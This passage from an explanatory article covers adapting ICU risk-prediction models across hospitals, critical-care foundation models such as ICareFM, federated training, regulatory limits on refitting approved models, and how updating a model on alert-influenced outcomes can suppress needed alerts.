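The differences between the better strategies were small. In one comparison, domain adaptation had a C-statistic of 0.720, retraining 0.719 and merging 0.712. The contradiction with the English study may be partly a matter of terminology. Yang and colleagues adjusted every weight in a small network, which may be closer to what the sepsis comparison calls retraining. Their study did not include retraining as a separate strategy for comparison.

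The number of local patients also determines whether borrowing is worthwhile. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) hypothesised that a local model would start out worse than a borrowed one and overtake it as data accumulated. The figures from Bedfordshire and the larger trusts fit this pattern. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, which compared MIMIC-IV with a European university hospital, concluded that outside models or data help only when local data are scarce or absent. It also found that simple models such as logistic regression transferred between the two hospitals more reliably than complex ones, which often overfitted to local patterns.

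### Foundation models for patient records

To build a foundation model, developers first train a large network on records from many hospitals without giving it a particular outcome to predict. They often train it to forecast what the records will contain next. A hospital then adapts the network to its own task, ideally using data from few local patients.

*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* describes ICareFM, a foundation model trained on 650,000 intensive care stays from the United States, Europe and China. Its evaluators measure its value in "local patient equivalence", the number of local patients with recorded outcomes that a hospital would need to build an equally accurate model. In a test on seven prediction tasks at the Robert Bosch hospital in Stuttgart, ICareFM did better than local models trained on more than 60,000 stays, according to a talk announcement from CAIM (2026), a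 centre for medical AI in Vienna. Few hospitals could collect that many stays in a decade. The evaluators had adapted ICareFM in stages before the test, so the result doesn't show that a hospital could use the model without adapting it.

Other results suggest a smaller reduction in the local data needed. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) describes a smaller model that improved on ordinary training mainly when the new hospital had fewer than 5,000 stays. This model was trained on fewer sources than ICareFM, but the two tests also measured different things, so the gap between 5,000 stays and ICareFM's 60,000 can't be attributed to scale alone. According to the paper, ICareFM's code and weights were not public in 2025, so hospitals could not test it independently.

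Records still need to be harmonised for foundation models. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) describes how much of the work goes into matching variables, including treatments, across databases before training. Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, reduce that work by giving the network each measurement's name, value, unit and time. They tested the network on three outside datasets with minimal fine-tuning. Including the unit should help when hospitals report results in different units, such as mg/dL and μmol/L, but two assays that report in the same unit would still look identical.

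Hospitals that can't share records can train a model together by exchanging its weights, which is called federated learning. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* reports that three American health systems trained models this way on 122,251 intensive care admissions and kept most of the accuracy of training on pooled records. They too had to convert their records to a common format first.

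### What repairs cost

Small hospitals have the least data for restoring a model's accuracy. Three hospitals in the Netherlands use a commercial model that predicts whether patients will have to return to intensive care, and each has a version trained on its own records. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes this local training as slow and expensive, and possibly infeasible for hospitals with little data.

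Repairs can also affect a model's legal status. In the United States and the European Union, many prediction models count as medical devices, and a regulator's approval covers the version it reviewed. A hospital that refits the weights may be using an unapproved device. Converting the inputs leaves the approved model unchanged, which is one reason to try that first. US law also lets manufacturers get advance approval for specific planned changes, but this helps a hospital only if the change it needs is among them.

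Every correction needs to be kept up to date. If the hospital that adds 0.56 g/dL to its albumin results later goes back to the green dye and nobody removes the conversion, its albumin values will be 0.56 g/dL too high. An intercept correction also goes out of date when treatment improves, just as the original EuroSCORE did when deaths after heart surgery fell.

Updating a model while doctors are using it can also stop alerts for patients who need them. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of death without treatment, and its alerts lead to treatment that cuts deaths from 40 to 20. An update based on these outcomes would lower the predicted risk for similar patients to 20%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, these patients would no longer trigger one, and if doctors then stopped giving the treatment, 40 in 100 would die again. To avoid this, whoever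 updates the model has to know which patients were treated because of an alert, and patient records often don't show that.
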